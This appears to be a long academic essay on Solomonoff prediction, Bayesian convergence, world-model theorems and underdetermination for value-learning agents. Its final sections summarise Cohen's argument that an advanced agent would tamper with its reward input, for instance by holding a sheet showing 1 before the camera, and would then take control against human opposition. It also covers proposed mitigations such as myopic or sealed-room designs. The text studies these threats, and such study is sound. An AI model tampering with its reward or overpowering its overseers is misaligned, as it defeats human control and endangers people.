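Under Solomonoff's *universal prior*, a program of ℓ bits has a weight of 2 to the power of −ℓ, the probability that ℓ tosses of a fair coin would produce it. No program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of the actual world, *K*, is the length of the shortest program for it. The prior gives that world a weight of about 2 to the power of −*K*, so the limit on the total error becomes *K* ln 2, or *K* bits. Each extra bit in a program halves the odds on its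 world, and one observation that favors that world two to one restores them. According to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Solomonoff published the first limit of this kind 14 years after he proposed the method.

In a world without chance, the limit also applies to the number of mistakes. Suppose the agent always guesses whichever of 0 and 1 it considers more probable. When it guesses wrong, it gave the correct symbol a probability of at most one half, so each mistake adds at least one bit to its total loss. If a 1,000-bit program generates the world, the agent will make at most about 1,000 mistakes.

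This limit can be far too high. Chernov and colleagues consider a sequence that endlessly repeats one random-looking image of 512 by 512 pixels. Its shortest program has to contain the image, which takes about 6.3 million bits, so the limit is just as large. Yet any sensible method would expect the same image again after seeing it a few times. They therefore prove a second limit, on future errors. It replaces *K* with the length of the shortest program that generates the world given the past observations, plus a term for the number of those observations. After the first image, almost nothing remains to be learned, so the second limit is small.

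Neither limit shows when the agent's errors will come. For a simple problem, such as estimating the bias of a coin, statisticians can say how quickly the error shrinks. The typical error after *n* tosses is proportional to 1/√*n*, and after 10,000 tosses of a nearly fair coin it is about 0.005. Chernov and colleagues remark that the universal prior rules out useful statements of this sort, because it covers so many worlds. One of these worlds produces 0 for a billion steps and 1 from then on. Its program is only a little longer than the one for 0 forever, since "a billion" has a short description. An agent in that world will predict almost perfectly for a billion steps, then confidently predict another 0 when the next output is 1.

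*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* calls the convergence rapid. In a world without chance, the probability the agent gives to a wrong symbol at step *t* is below 1/*t* at all but a vanishing fraction of steps. That would reassure someone who bets a small sum on every symbol, but an agent that has to decide once whether to turn a valley into forest may have to do so at one of the exceptional steps.

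The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. In Python, the shortest program for 0 forever is shorter than the one for ten 0s followed by 1s. But another language could have a basic command for "ten 0s and then 1s" and need several lines for 0 forever. After seeing ten 0s, an agent that measures length in the second language may expect a 1. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth calls such languages "gruesome", after the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented color *grue*, which applies to things that are green and already observed or blue and not yet observed. The emeralds seen so far fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", and the green hypothesis is simpler only if the language has a basic word for green.

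The choice of language can greatly change an agent's beliefs, although its effect is usually said to disappear in the end. A program in one language will run in another with a translator in front of it, so the two measures of length differ by at most the length of the translator. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that the method succeeds in the limit even with a terrible choice. But a translator of 300 bits can change the odds between two worlds by a factor of about 10⁹⁰. To undo this, the agent would need 300 observations that each favor the other world by two to one, and it may never get them if the question is what a letter in a sealed envelope is about. A poor choice can also give most of the weight to worlds that are simulations, or lead the agent to believe that experiments are too dangerous to try.

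### The whole future, and other people's opinions

The limit on the total error applies to predictions of the next observation. A value learner also has to forecast events far ahead, such as whether a forest will still be standing in a century, and being nearly right about each next observation does not guarantee that these forecasts are accurate. Suppose one forecaster gives a forest fire no chance in any year, and another gives it a chance of 1/2 in the first year, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, independently of what happened before. Their forecasts for the coming year get closer and closer, but the first is always certain that there will never be a fire, and the second that there will eventually be one.

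In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that a Bayesian agent avoids this trap if it gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability in the actual world. Dominance ensures this condition holds whenever the actual world has positive weight. Under this condition, the largest difference between the agent's probability and the correct one, across all events that the observations could settle, goes to zero with probability 1. These include events in the infinite future. The second forecaster's prior fails the condition if there will never be a fire, because it gave that outcome zero probability.

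The theorem also applies to two agents with different priors, if they agree on which events have probability zero. Each is then certain that shared evidence will bring their opinions together. Statisticians have long used this result to answer the complaint that Bayesian methods are subjective.

An older theorem, which goes back to Paul Lévy (1937) and Joseph Doob (1949), concerns belief in a hypothesis instead of predictions. If the complete sequence of observations would show whether the hypothesis is true, the agent is certain that its probability for the hypothesis will approach 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Huttegger, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, explains this by comparing the agent's probabilities to a gambler's funds in a series of fair bets. Suppose the agent gives trees a probability of 0.7 and schools 0.3. It expects the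 next gift to go to forestry with probability 0.65, which would raise trees to about 0.86, and to education with probability 0.35, which would lower trees to 0.4. The average of these two values for trees, weighted by their chances, is still 0.7. A sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value is a *martingale*. If its values stay between fixed limits, as probabilities do, it converges with probability 1, and if the observations decide the question, it converges to the truth.

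When the evidence does not decide which world is actual, the agent's probability still settles down, but it may settle on any value. *An Axiomatic Theory of Inductive Inference* (Pomatto and Sandroni, 2017) mentions two processes that differ only in the first period. For example, one hypothesis could give the author's first gift a 0.9 chance of going to forestry and the other a 0.1 chance, while they agree about all later gifts. An agent that starts at even odds will be at 9 to 1 after the first gift, and no later gift can change those odds. One time in ten, they will favor the false hypothesis, though the agent's forecasts will still be perfect from the second gift on.

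This matters more to a value learner than to a weather forecaster, because a value criterion may pick out different utility functions under the two hypotheses. A forecaster can ignore any difference that doesn't affect the weather. The theorems guarantee good predictions, but they guarantee belief in the right world only to the extent that predictions under the different hypotheses continue to differ.

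### Certain of its own success

The probability of 1 in Doob's theorem comes from the agent's own prior, which gives total probability zero to the set F of observation sequences on which the agent would fail to reach the truth. By dominance, P(F) is at least P(w\*) P(F | w\*), where w\* is the actual world. So if the prior gives w\* positive probability, F also has probability zero in the actual world, and other people should share the agent's certainty that it will reach the truth. An agent whose prior gives w\* probability zero is just as certain, but this argument does not justify its certainty.

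Belot (2013) objects to this certainty in *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). He imagines an agent that sees a sequence of 0s and 1s, one symbol at a time, and wants to know whether the sequence has some property that no finite part of it can settle, such as being periodic. He calls the agent open-minded if, whatever it has seen so far, some continuation would bring its probability that the sequence is periodic to one half or more, and another would bring it below one half.

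Someone who knows the agent's prior can build a sequence that defeats it. They first show the agent symbols that raise its probability that the sequence is periodic to at least one half. Then they continue as a non-periodic sequence would until that probability falls below one half. Some periodic sequence still fits everything shown so far, so they can follow it until the probability is back to at least one half. They repeat this forever, and the agent never makes up its mind. An agent that is not open-minded will at some point settle on an answer for good, and some continuation will make that answer wrong. Every prior therefore fails on infinitely many sequences, and an open-minded prior fails on nearly all of them, in a sense of "nearly all" that Belot takes from topology. The agent gives the set of sequences on which it fails a probability of zero.

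Belot finds it reasonable to choose the best prior one can find and still think that it may fail in the actual world. A Bayesian agent cannot think this about its own prior. It is as sure of success on this problem, which is close to hopeless, as it is on the easy problem of estimating a coin's bias.

He also reports a result by the statistician David Freedman that needs no malicious opponent. Suppose an agent estimates the probabilities of the outcomes of a repeatable experiment. If the number of possible outcomes is finite, the agent will converge on the truth as long as its prior gives positive probability to every neighborhood of the truth. This condition is not enough when the number is infinite. For any true hypothesis and any false one, there is then a prior that meets the condition but makes the agent more and more certain of the false hypothesis as ordinary data come in. With most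 such priors, the agent fails to converge on the truth for most hypotheses, again in the topological sense of "most". So giving some probability to worlds that closely resemble the actual one, but none to the actual one itself, does not guarantee that the agent will converge on the truth.

*The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025) observes that most of Belot's critics have accepted his demand for open-mindedness and attacked his other assumptions. Huttegger has reservations even about the demand, since no prior can be open-minded about every question at once. His main reply is that nobody ever observes an infinite sequence. An agent's data always fit some sequences on which it will succeed and others on which it will fail, so it can never tell which kind it is observing. He therefore adopts a framework by Andrey Kolmogorov in which the basic objects are outcomes such as "the first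 three symbols are 110". Two sets of sequences count as the same if the prior gives their difference a probability of zero. In this framework the agent converges to the truth without exception.

Huttegger admits that this may look like hiding the failures, but he replies that the framework ignores only distinctions that finite observation could never make. That is a fair answer for a scientist who wants to predict data, but a value criterion can depend on such distinctions, for instance on whether suffering ever ends for good. Huttegger also agrees that the convergence theorems, which make substantial assumptions about the learning situation, should not be overstated. In a later paper, *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022), he accepts that standard probability theory cannot adequately express the worry that no finite investigation can reach some hypotheses. He replaces it with a nonstandard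 theory in which an agent can give its own failure a positive probability.

Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, object to Belot's topological standard for which sets of sequences are negligible. By that standard, the sequences in which the share of heads approaches one half are negligible, so anyone who believes that a coin is fair would count as arrogant. In all but a topologically negligible set of sequences, the share of heads swings forever, coming arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1. An agent that gave probability zero to everything topologically negligible would have to be certain of such swings, whatever the coin did. Cisewski and colleagues would instead judge an agent's modesty by how wide a range of rival opinions it could come to agree with through shared evidence. By this standard, a person who thinks every morning that the world will probably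 end in the afternoon is immodest, because shared evidence could bring them into agreement only with fellow pessimists. Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, reply that Belot never endorsed conditions this strong and that a better version of his argument is available.

A third response gives up *countable additivity*, the rule that, for an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities, the probability that one of them is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities. In *Bayesian humility*, Elga (2015) points out that Bayesians who reject this rule are free to doubt that they will reach the truth.

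Pomatto and Sandroni work out what such doubts involve. Suppose an agent gives "1 forever" a probability of one half and divides the other half among the laws "1 through step *t*, then 0 forever", with 1/4 for *t* = 1, 1/8 for *t* = 2 and so on. After ten 1s, the odds on "1 forever" against all the remaining laws are 512 to 1. Without countable additivity, the agent could give each switching date a probability of zero and still give all the dates together one half. Any finite run of 1s then rules out only laws with probability zero, so the odds stay even.

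Pomatto and Sandroni distinguish doubt about whether nature follows any law from doubt about which law it follows, and they prove that a prior excludes both doubts exactly when it is countably additive. An agent whose prior is not countably additive can therefore keep some doubt that a law will hold forever. But Pomatto and Sandroni also prove that such an agent becomes confident about the near future. If the data keep fitting a law, the agent's probability that they will fit it for any fixed number of further steps, such as the next thousand, approaches 1.

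### From the ideal to a real agent

No program can find the shortest program for every sequence, so a real agent has to stop searching after a fixed time and use the shortest one it has found. Levin's universal search runs all programs side by side and gives a program of ℓ bits a share of the time proportional to 2^(−ℓ). *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) describes this search as an optimal way to approximate Solomonoff's method. A 20-bit program gets about a millionth of the time, so finding it takes about a million times as long as running it. The ideal agent makes at most about 1,000 mistakes while learning to predict a world generated by a 1,000-bit program, but finding that program by Levin's search would take about 10³⁰¹ times as long as running it, so the search would never finish in practice.

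Approximation also undermines the usual answer about languages, which is the dilemma in Neth's title. Universal priors in different languages converge because each gives positive probability to everything that the others do. But by Putnam's argument, every computable prior rules out some computable sequence, and two such priors may rule out different ones. Neth's simplest example is a prior that treats every symbol as a fair coin toss. It gives an endless sequence of 0s a probability of zero, while another computable prior may be certain of that sequence. After a thousand 0s, the first prior still gives the next 0 a probability of one half, while the second gives it a probability of 1.

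Two agents with such priors may never agree. Neth cites a theorem by Nielsen and Stewart that applies when one agent's prior gives positive probability to something the other's rules out. The first agent must then give positive probability to the same evidence driving the two toward maximal disagreement. So a defender of Solomonoff's method can have priors that converge or priors that a machine can use, but not both. One could require all approximations to rule out the same sequences, but that would be a substantive assumption about the world, and the universal prior was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

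Neth considers the objection that an agent might really hold the universal prior and use the approximation only to calculate with it. He doubts that this is possible, because plausibly a physical agent can represent and act on only a computable prior. This seems right, since if all of a machine's forecasts and decisions come from the approximation, it is hard to see what would make the universal prior the one it holds.

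The limit on the total error still holds for smaller sets of hypotheses, because its proof works for any mixture. An agent that averages over ten thousand hypotheses with equal weights will have a total error of at most 9.2 if one of them is true. But the proof covers only agents that predict with a mixture, or that never assign the evidence a probability too far below its probability in the actual world. A neural network trained to predict its data may or may not meet either condition, and finding out requires looking at what it has learned.

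## Whether competence implies an accurate model of the world

Bostrom gives a reason to expect a powerful AI's beliefs to be accurate, and he does so without assuming anything about how the AI reasons. The reason is in his note on P(w | E, y), the probability of each world given the agent's evidence and action (p. 293).

The argument has two premises. To be intelligent at all, an AI must be able to reach reasonably accurate probabilities for many relevant factual possibilities. An AI that falls too far short of this will not pose the kind of danger that concerns Bostrom, presumably because its plans would fail. So people who work on giving an AI good values can leave the factual probabilities to whoever makes it intelligent.

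The facts relevant to acting effectively may not be the facts that decide what is valuable. Bostrom himself says in the same note that an AI's beliefs might be good enough for effective action but too poor for it to think correctly about some possibilities of great normative importance. His examples include priors that assign zero probability to an infinite universe, to minds distinct from matter, or to irreducible moral facts (pp. 224–225). He compares an AI with a badly chosen prior to a "quick-witted person whose worldview is predicated on a false dogma", and he sees no obvious reason why it could not be effective enough to take control of the world. He does expect a wide range of priors to lead a superintelligence to very similar beliefs in the end (p. 227), but this can only happen for questions on which the AI's data have some bearing.

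Bostrom does not say how accurate a competent agent's beliefs must be, or what they must be accurate about. Several theorems published since 2024 give partial answers.

### Reading a model off an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked what an agent must know about its environment if it can achieve many different goals there. The environment has a finite number of states, and the probabilities of moving between them never change. The agent can get from any state to any other and always sees which state it is in. A goal is a chain of subgoals to reach in order, or a choice between several such chains. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ on goals of length *n* if, for every goal with up to *n* subgoals, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how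 the agent works inside or how it learned.

An outsider can provably work out the probabilities of the environment just by giving the agent goals and watching what it does. Suppose a gardening robot plants saplings that each take root with a probability of 0.7, which the outsider does not know. The outsider asks the robot to plant ten saplings. Before it starts, the robot must press either a red button, in which case it succeeds if at most *r* saplings take root, or a green button, in which case it succeeds if more than *r* do. If *r* is 6, green succeeds with a probability of 0.65. If *r* is 7, red succeeds with a probability of 0.62. A perfect robot therefore switches from green to red when *r* reaches 7. It would switch at the same point for any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74, so the outsider can infer that the true value lies in this range. With *n* saplings, the width of the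 range shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*.

A less than perfect robot may switch too early or too late. If the true probability is P, the error in the outsider's estimate is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For P = 0.7, this gives the following limits.

| Length of goals | Failure rate 10% | Failure rate 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.02 |

An agent that succeeds at long enough goals even a tenth as often as it could must contain an accurate model of the world.

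Richens and colleagues also tried a version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random movement, and those trained on longer records could handle longer goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not apply to any of them. The average error in the extracted models still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, as the theorem would suggest.

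The theorem does not apply to an agent that only has to reach a goal in the next step. To give a sapling the best chance of taking root, the agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. If watering works with probability 0.9 and fertilizer with probability 0.8, the agent should water, and it should also water if the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of a perfect agent of this kind put no limit on any of the probabilities.

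The theorem also allows large relative errors about rare events. If an event's probability P is 0.001, an agent with a failure rate of 10% on goals of length 100 may be off by nearly 0.005, so it could treat the event as impossible. A fire that destroys a whole valley may be this rare and still greatly affect whether planting there is a good idea.

Richens and colleagues claim to have proved only that the agent's choices contain the information in the model. The agent need not use that model to plan, and the theorem does not settle what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

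### Causes of what the agent is judged on

An earlier theorem, from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), concerns agents that keep the same goal while their environment changes. Each change either acts directly on one variable, for example by fixing its value, or is a random mixture of such changes. The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment. If the agent chooses well after all these changes, then in almost every decision problem an outsider can recover the causes and probabilities of everything that influences the agent's utility.

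Suppose an agent earns 1 for planting alders on wet ground or pines on dry ground, and nothing otherwise. The ground is naturally wet with probability 0.8, and the agent must choose before seeing it. An outsider announces that they will leave the ground alone with probability *q* and otherwise drain it. Alders then earn 0.8*q* on average and pines earn 1 − 0.8*q*. Both earn 0.5 when *q* = 0.625, so the best choice changes there. If the outsider sees the agent switch at that point, they can divide 0.5 by 0.625 to recover the 0.8 probability that the ground is naturally wet.

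If the agent's choices are only slightly worse than the best, the recovered model has only small errors, though it may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find good choices after such changes.

An agent needs to know more to cope with changes to its environment than to pursue new goals in a stable one. Ferns may grow where the soil is damp, or they may keep the soil damp. An agent with new goals can plan without knowing which is the cause, as Richens and colleagues show with a more abstract example. But it needs to know which is the cause if someone may pull up the ferns.

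The theorem covers only variables that influence the utility by which the agent is judged, and this restriction is important for a value learner. Suppose designers train an agent to maximize timber yields. Whether the letter in the envelope is about trees or schools does not affect the yield, so the theorem gives no reason to think that the agent will learn what the letter is about. Judging the agent by the right utility function would solve this problem, but the designers want a value learner because they do not know that function.

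### When the agent sees only part of the world

No real agent observes the complete state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves a version of the 2025 theorem for agents that observe only part of their environment and may act at random. This version also requires the failure rate to be below one half. Otherwise the robot could choose between red and green by tossing a coin, which succeeds at least half as often as the best choice, and the outsider would learn nothing from its choices.

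The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that this is possible because the goals refer to the real states. A blindfolded robot that knows the odds can press the right button, move at random until it has planted ten saplings, and succeed without finding out that it did. If the goals refer only to observations, however, an optimal agent doesn't have to know the underlying world.

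This matters because people can train and test an agent only on outcomes that they or their instruments can observe. If nobody ever opens the envelope, no score can depend directly on the letter's contents.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) defines competence in terms of observations. The agent bets on whether a given series of actions will lead to certain observations, and it only has to do well on average. Suppose the observations have a probability of 0.7. An agent whose success rate is within 2% of the best possible must then choose the right side of the bet at least 96% of the time. If the probability is 0.51, an agent with the same shortfall can choose the wrong side half the time. The agent's memory must also distinguish between two pasts that call for opposite, confident bets.

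Bets of this kind show which outcome the agent considers more likely, but not by how much. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 lead to the same choice. Nayebi constructs two environments in which the probabilities differ but the best bets are always the same. To find the probabilities, one can let the agent choose between each bet and a series of lotteries with known chances. With ten evenly spaced lotteries, perfect choices determine a probability to within 0.05.

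Even then, an outsider learns only what the agent predicts it will observe. Nayebi points out that different hidden processes can produce the same behavior on every test up to a given length, so good performance does not show that the agent has identified the right process.

Some facts remain undetermined even if the agent sees every state and knows all the transition probabilities. Suppose half of all patients recover from an illness, whether or not they take a certain drug. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and harm everyone who would have recovered. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases. Nayebi proves that in general these probabilities do not settle *counterfactual* questions, which ask what would have happened if the agent had acted differently in the same situation. A utility function that counts harm to individuals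 would assign very different values to these two worlds.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what a competent predictor had learned in a domain whose laws are known. They simulated planets orbiting suns under Newton's laws, with starting conditions that gave orbits like those of real planets outside our solar system. They left out the attraction between planets, which is tiny compared with the sun's. They turned the coordinates into sequences of 1,000 observations and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to predict them. The network learned to predict orbits accurately, including those in solar systems it had not seen.

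Next, Vafa and colleagues trained the network further on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point of its path. Newton's law makes this force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. If the network's knowledge of orbits had been organized around this law, a few examples should have been enough for it to predict other forces, but its predictions were poor. They then searched for formulas that would fit the network's predictions across many solar systems. The formulas they found did not resemble Newton's law and varied with the sample of data.

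The researchers also developed a more general test. They repeatedly train a network on small invented datasets that give each state of the world a random label, 0 or 1, and then check how it labels new inputs. A network that has learned the states should give the same label to two inputs that represent the same state, and often give different labels to inputs that represent different states. In the board game Othello, a state is an arrangement of pieces. The networks tended to give the same label to arrangements with the same legal next moves, even if the pieces stood in different places.

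These findings are compatible with the theorems about competent agents. Richens and colleagues define a world model as a set of probabilities for what happens next, and the orbit network predicted that well. Kepler used ellipses to predict the planets' paths decades before Newton explained those paths by gravity. In Newton's law, the force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but its orbit around a much heavier sun hardly depends on that mass, so a network can predict orbits well with little information about it.

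The orbit network was trained only on coordinates, so the experiment doesn't show what a network with broader training would learn. Vafa and colleagues report that networks that scored higher on their test also did better when trained on new tasks that depend on the underlying state. This supports Bostrom's first premise to some extent, since an agent that has to do well at many such tasks would benefit from learning the state itself.

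### Whether capable models come to agree

If networks with different designs and training data all arrived at the same picture of the world, that would be some evidence that the picture is accurate. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that something like this is happening. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarizes their Platonic Representation Hypothesis as the claim that increasingly capable models converge toward a shared statistical representation of the world.

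A *representation* is the list of numbers into which a network converts an input such as a picture or a sentence. The numbers from two networks can't be compared directly, so researchers compare which inputs each network places close together. For example, an image model might place a photograph of an oak near one of a beech, and a language model might do the same with their captions. The idea behind the hypothesis, according to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), is that pictures and texts are projections of the same reality, so models that place the same things close together across both may be approximating the structure of that reality.

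*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but adds that there is no consensus about what the representations converge to. But Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores just because they are larger. When they corrected the scores for the similarity expected by chance, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The networks still matched in which inputs were neighbors, but not in the distances between them.

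Shi, Han and colleagues replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) that the correction itself can make the convergence disappear, because the scores being corrected are the highest found across a network's many processing layers. They therefore consider it an open question whether the overall structure converges.

Agreement between models would still not show that they are right about everything. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) notes that two representations may match on the inputs used for the comparison but differ on others. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues against inferring a single underlying reality from convergence, because some of the apparent agreement may come from spurious correlations.

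Nayebi's work suggests another reason for caution. He proves that two agents must draw exactly the same distinctions, and so leave out the same things, if both come arbitrarily close to perfect results on the same tests and remember nothing the tests do not require. If no test depends on whether fish feel pain, neither agent needs to represent it, and their agreement is not evidence either way.

### Facts that a value criterion can rely on

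A competent agent has to get many facts right. A robot that can run a tree nursery for decades has to be roughly right about soil, weather, and how its customers and neighbors react to what it does, because its plans would often fail if it were badly wrong. Bostrom's first premise is well supported for facts of this kind.

Competence at these tasks doesn't show that the robot knows what the letter says, because it can plant a forest or build a school equally well even if it is wrong about the text. The designers could make success depend on accurate beliefs about letters by having the agent predict what many other authors wrote and then opening their letters to check. An agent that does well on this test must have learned how authors' behavior relates to their letters. It could apply this knowledge to the sealed letter, provided that its author is not too different from the others.

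A good candidate for this kind of testing is a value criterion that refers to what people would say about an outcome if asked. An agent that works with people has to predict their answers anyway, and they can correct its mistakes. It is much harder to test an agent's beliefs about which beings are conscious, whether there are irreducible moral facts, or what distant civilizations want, as Bostrom's "Hail Mary" approach would require. An agent may complete a long task while mistaken about whether its surroundings are real, if the same actions work either way.

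One could object that intelligence consists largely of general methods of reasoning, which an agent can also apply to questions it hasn't been tested on. Astronomers learned what stars are made of by using physics that they had tested on Earth. Bostrom hopes for something similar when he suggests, on page 225, giving an AI the same fundamental principles for forming beliefs that people use. The theorems don't rule this out, but the orbit network shows that a system can do very well at its task with a patchwork of rules that fail elsewhere. An agent with sound general methods and one with such a patchwork might get the same score on every test their designers can run and still reach different conclusions about what is valuable.

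## Different worlds that produce the same evidence

Suppose the agent opens the envelope and finds a letter asking for trees. In world A, the author wrote this letter. In world B, the author asked for schools, and a forger replaced that letter with this one. Before opening the envelope, the agent thought that the author was equally likely to ask for either and that forgers swap one letter in ten for its opposite. Reading the letter rules out every world in which it asks for schools but leaves both A and B possible, with odds of 9 to 1 in favor of A.

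Rereading the letter won't help the agent find out which world is actual. The letter is certain to contain the same request for trees in both worlds, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 9 to 1, even after a thousand readings.

A and B are *observationally equivalent* for an agent that only rereads the letter, because they give the same probability to everything it will observe. If the agent sent the paper to a laboratory, the ink might reveal the forgery, though such tests have costs. But in another version of B, the forger used the author's own pen and left no trace anywhere, so no test can distinguish that world from A.

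This matters if the value criterion is "what the author wrote", which is the tree function in A and the school function in B. If the right project is worth 10 and the wrong one 0, planting trees has an expected value of 9 and building a school has an expected value of 1. The agent will plant trees, and it will never learn whether it was in B, the one-in-ten case where that was a mistake. The designers could remove the uncertainty by changing the criterion to "what the paper in the envelope says", which is the tree function in both worlds. But in B, the agent would then be certain that it should do what the forger wanted.

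### Why simplicity has to come from the prior

Philosophers call this problem the *underdetermination* of theory by evidence. In 1906 the physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, because the prediction also depends on assumptions about the instruments and the circumstances. If the ink in the letter does not match the supposed author's other papers, the agent can conclude that someone else wrote it or that the supposed author borrowed a pen. W. V. Quine went further in 1951 and argued that people can keep believing any statement if they change enough of their other beliefs.

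This is a smaller problem for a Bayesian agent than it sounds, because each possible world already specifies which pen was used, and a world that needs an unlikely pen starts with a lower probability. But the world with a forger and the world with a borrowed pen may predict the mismatched ink equally well, and then the agent can't use the laboratory's results to decide between them either.

Sceptical hypotheses are the extreme case. In 1641 Descartes imagined that a powerful deceiver might be producing all his experiences. No experience can count against this hypothesis, because the deceiver would have produced that experience too. Goodman's "grue" hypothesis is less extreme, because it and "all emeralds are green" make different predictions about the next emerald, and the agent can test them by looking at it.

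The usual reply is that one should believe the simpler hypothesis, or the one that explains the evidence better. That favors world A, which needs only an author, over world B, which needs a forger with a motive and access to the envelope. This seems right. Bayes' rule can take account of simplicity only through the likelihoods or the prior, and the likelihoods are equal here, so the whole preference for A has to be in the prior. If describing the forger takes ten extra bits, the universal prior favors A by about 1,000 to 1, and no later evidence will raise or lower that figure.

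A bad prior usually does limited damage because evidence corrects it, but evidence never changes the relative odds of equivalent worlds. Another agent, whose programming language makes forgers easy to describe, might favor B by 1,000 to 1. It would predict every observation as well as the first agent, so neither agent's predictive record could show that its prior was better.

Evidence about other letters can help somewhat. Suppose the agent's estimate that forgers swap one letter in ten is an average over two kinds of town, which it considers equally likely. In honest towns forgers swap one letter in 20, and in dishonest towns three in 20. If the agent learns from other cases that it is in an honest town, the odds that the letter is genuine rise from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1. The agent has ruled out the worlds in dishonest towns, but the odds between any two equivalent worlds haven't changed. It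 can only learn this way if somebody has uncovered the other forgeries, so it learns little about how common perfect ones are.

### The number on the box

An AI that learns its goal from a reward signal has to interpret that signal, much as the agent has to interpret the letter. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that the AI cannot distinguish the message from what the message is about. People send a high reward to indicate that something in the world is good, but the AI may conclude that sending the reward pleased them, and "no observation can refute that".

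Michael Cohen explained the argument with a thought experiment on the podcast Hear This Idea, in the episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that represents how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. The box is always right, which sets aside the problem of measuring value. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as a reward. The agent doesn't know how this works and has to learn how its actions affect the number.

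In one example, a box displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1, and a camera reads that number to determine an agent's reward. Two hypotheses explain the agent's past rewards equally well. The reward equals the number on the box in what Cohen calls the distal model, and the number the camera reads in the proximal model. An agent that believes the distal model will try to improve the world, but one that believes the proximal model could instead put a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

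The agent can test the two models by putting a sheet showing a different number between the camera and the box. The reward will match the number on the sheet, because the reward reaches the agent through the camera. The experiment therefore refutes the distal model, which the designers wanted the agent to learn. No experiment of this kind could refute the proximal model in favor of the distal one.

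A value learner might interpret the result differently, treating the number it receives as a report about something else. The sheet of paper would then show only that a blocked camera gives false reports. This result fits both the hypothesis that the box's number is what matters and the hypothesis that the received number is what matters. The two can make the same predictions about everything the agent will ever observe and differ only in what they count as valuable. The second hypothesis gets no weight if the designers have written a criterion that clearly refers to the state of the world. But if the agent has to learn what they mean from the signal, its prior determines which hypothesis it favors.

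One of the interviewers suggested covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the designers would need a signal for this, such as a button. The data would then fit a new proximal model, in which reward is the number the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. This model is slightly more complicated than the old one. Cohen thought enough such steps might make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to consider, and he wanted people to study whether this could work.

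### Six assumptions and an objection

Cohen's conclusion is that a sufficiently advanced agent, planning for the long term in an unknown environment, would take control of its reward and cause everyone to die. It rests on six assumptions, which he defends in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

1. The agent thinks of hypotheses about its environment, including the origin of its reward, at least as well as a person would.
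2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands when information is worth its cost.
3. Its prior does not favor the distal model so strongly that it ignores the proximal one.
4. It can test the two models cheaply.
5. With a rich enough choice of actions, it can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out, such as securing its reward against all interference.
6. It can beat less capable opponents in a game if winning is possible.

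The first four assumptions lead the agent to run the test and adopt the proximal model. The last two lead it to act on that model and overcome human opposition. People would lose out even if the agent were not hostile to them, because it would always have a use for more resources. In the interview, Cohen gives the example of defending the camera against comets. An agent that can cut its risk of losing the reward from one in a million to one in ten million will do so, and the energy that people use to grow food would help it do so.

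Some designs avoid one of the assumptions. For an agent that cares only about its next few rewards, the experiment would take up much of the time that counts. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, describe another design, in which the agent shares a sealed room with a human operator and maximizes reward only until the operator leaves. Events outside the room then come too late to affect the reward. Their proof that the agent will eventually understand this relies on a prior that restricts the memory a world model may use, and on a further assumption that they tested empirically. The result therefore depends on how the prior ranks hypotheses, even with a sealed room.

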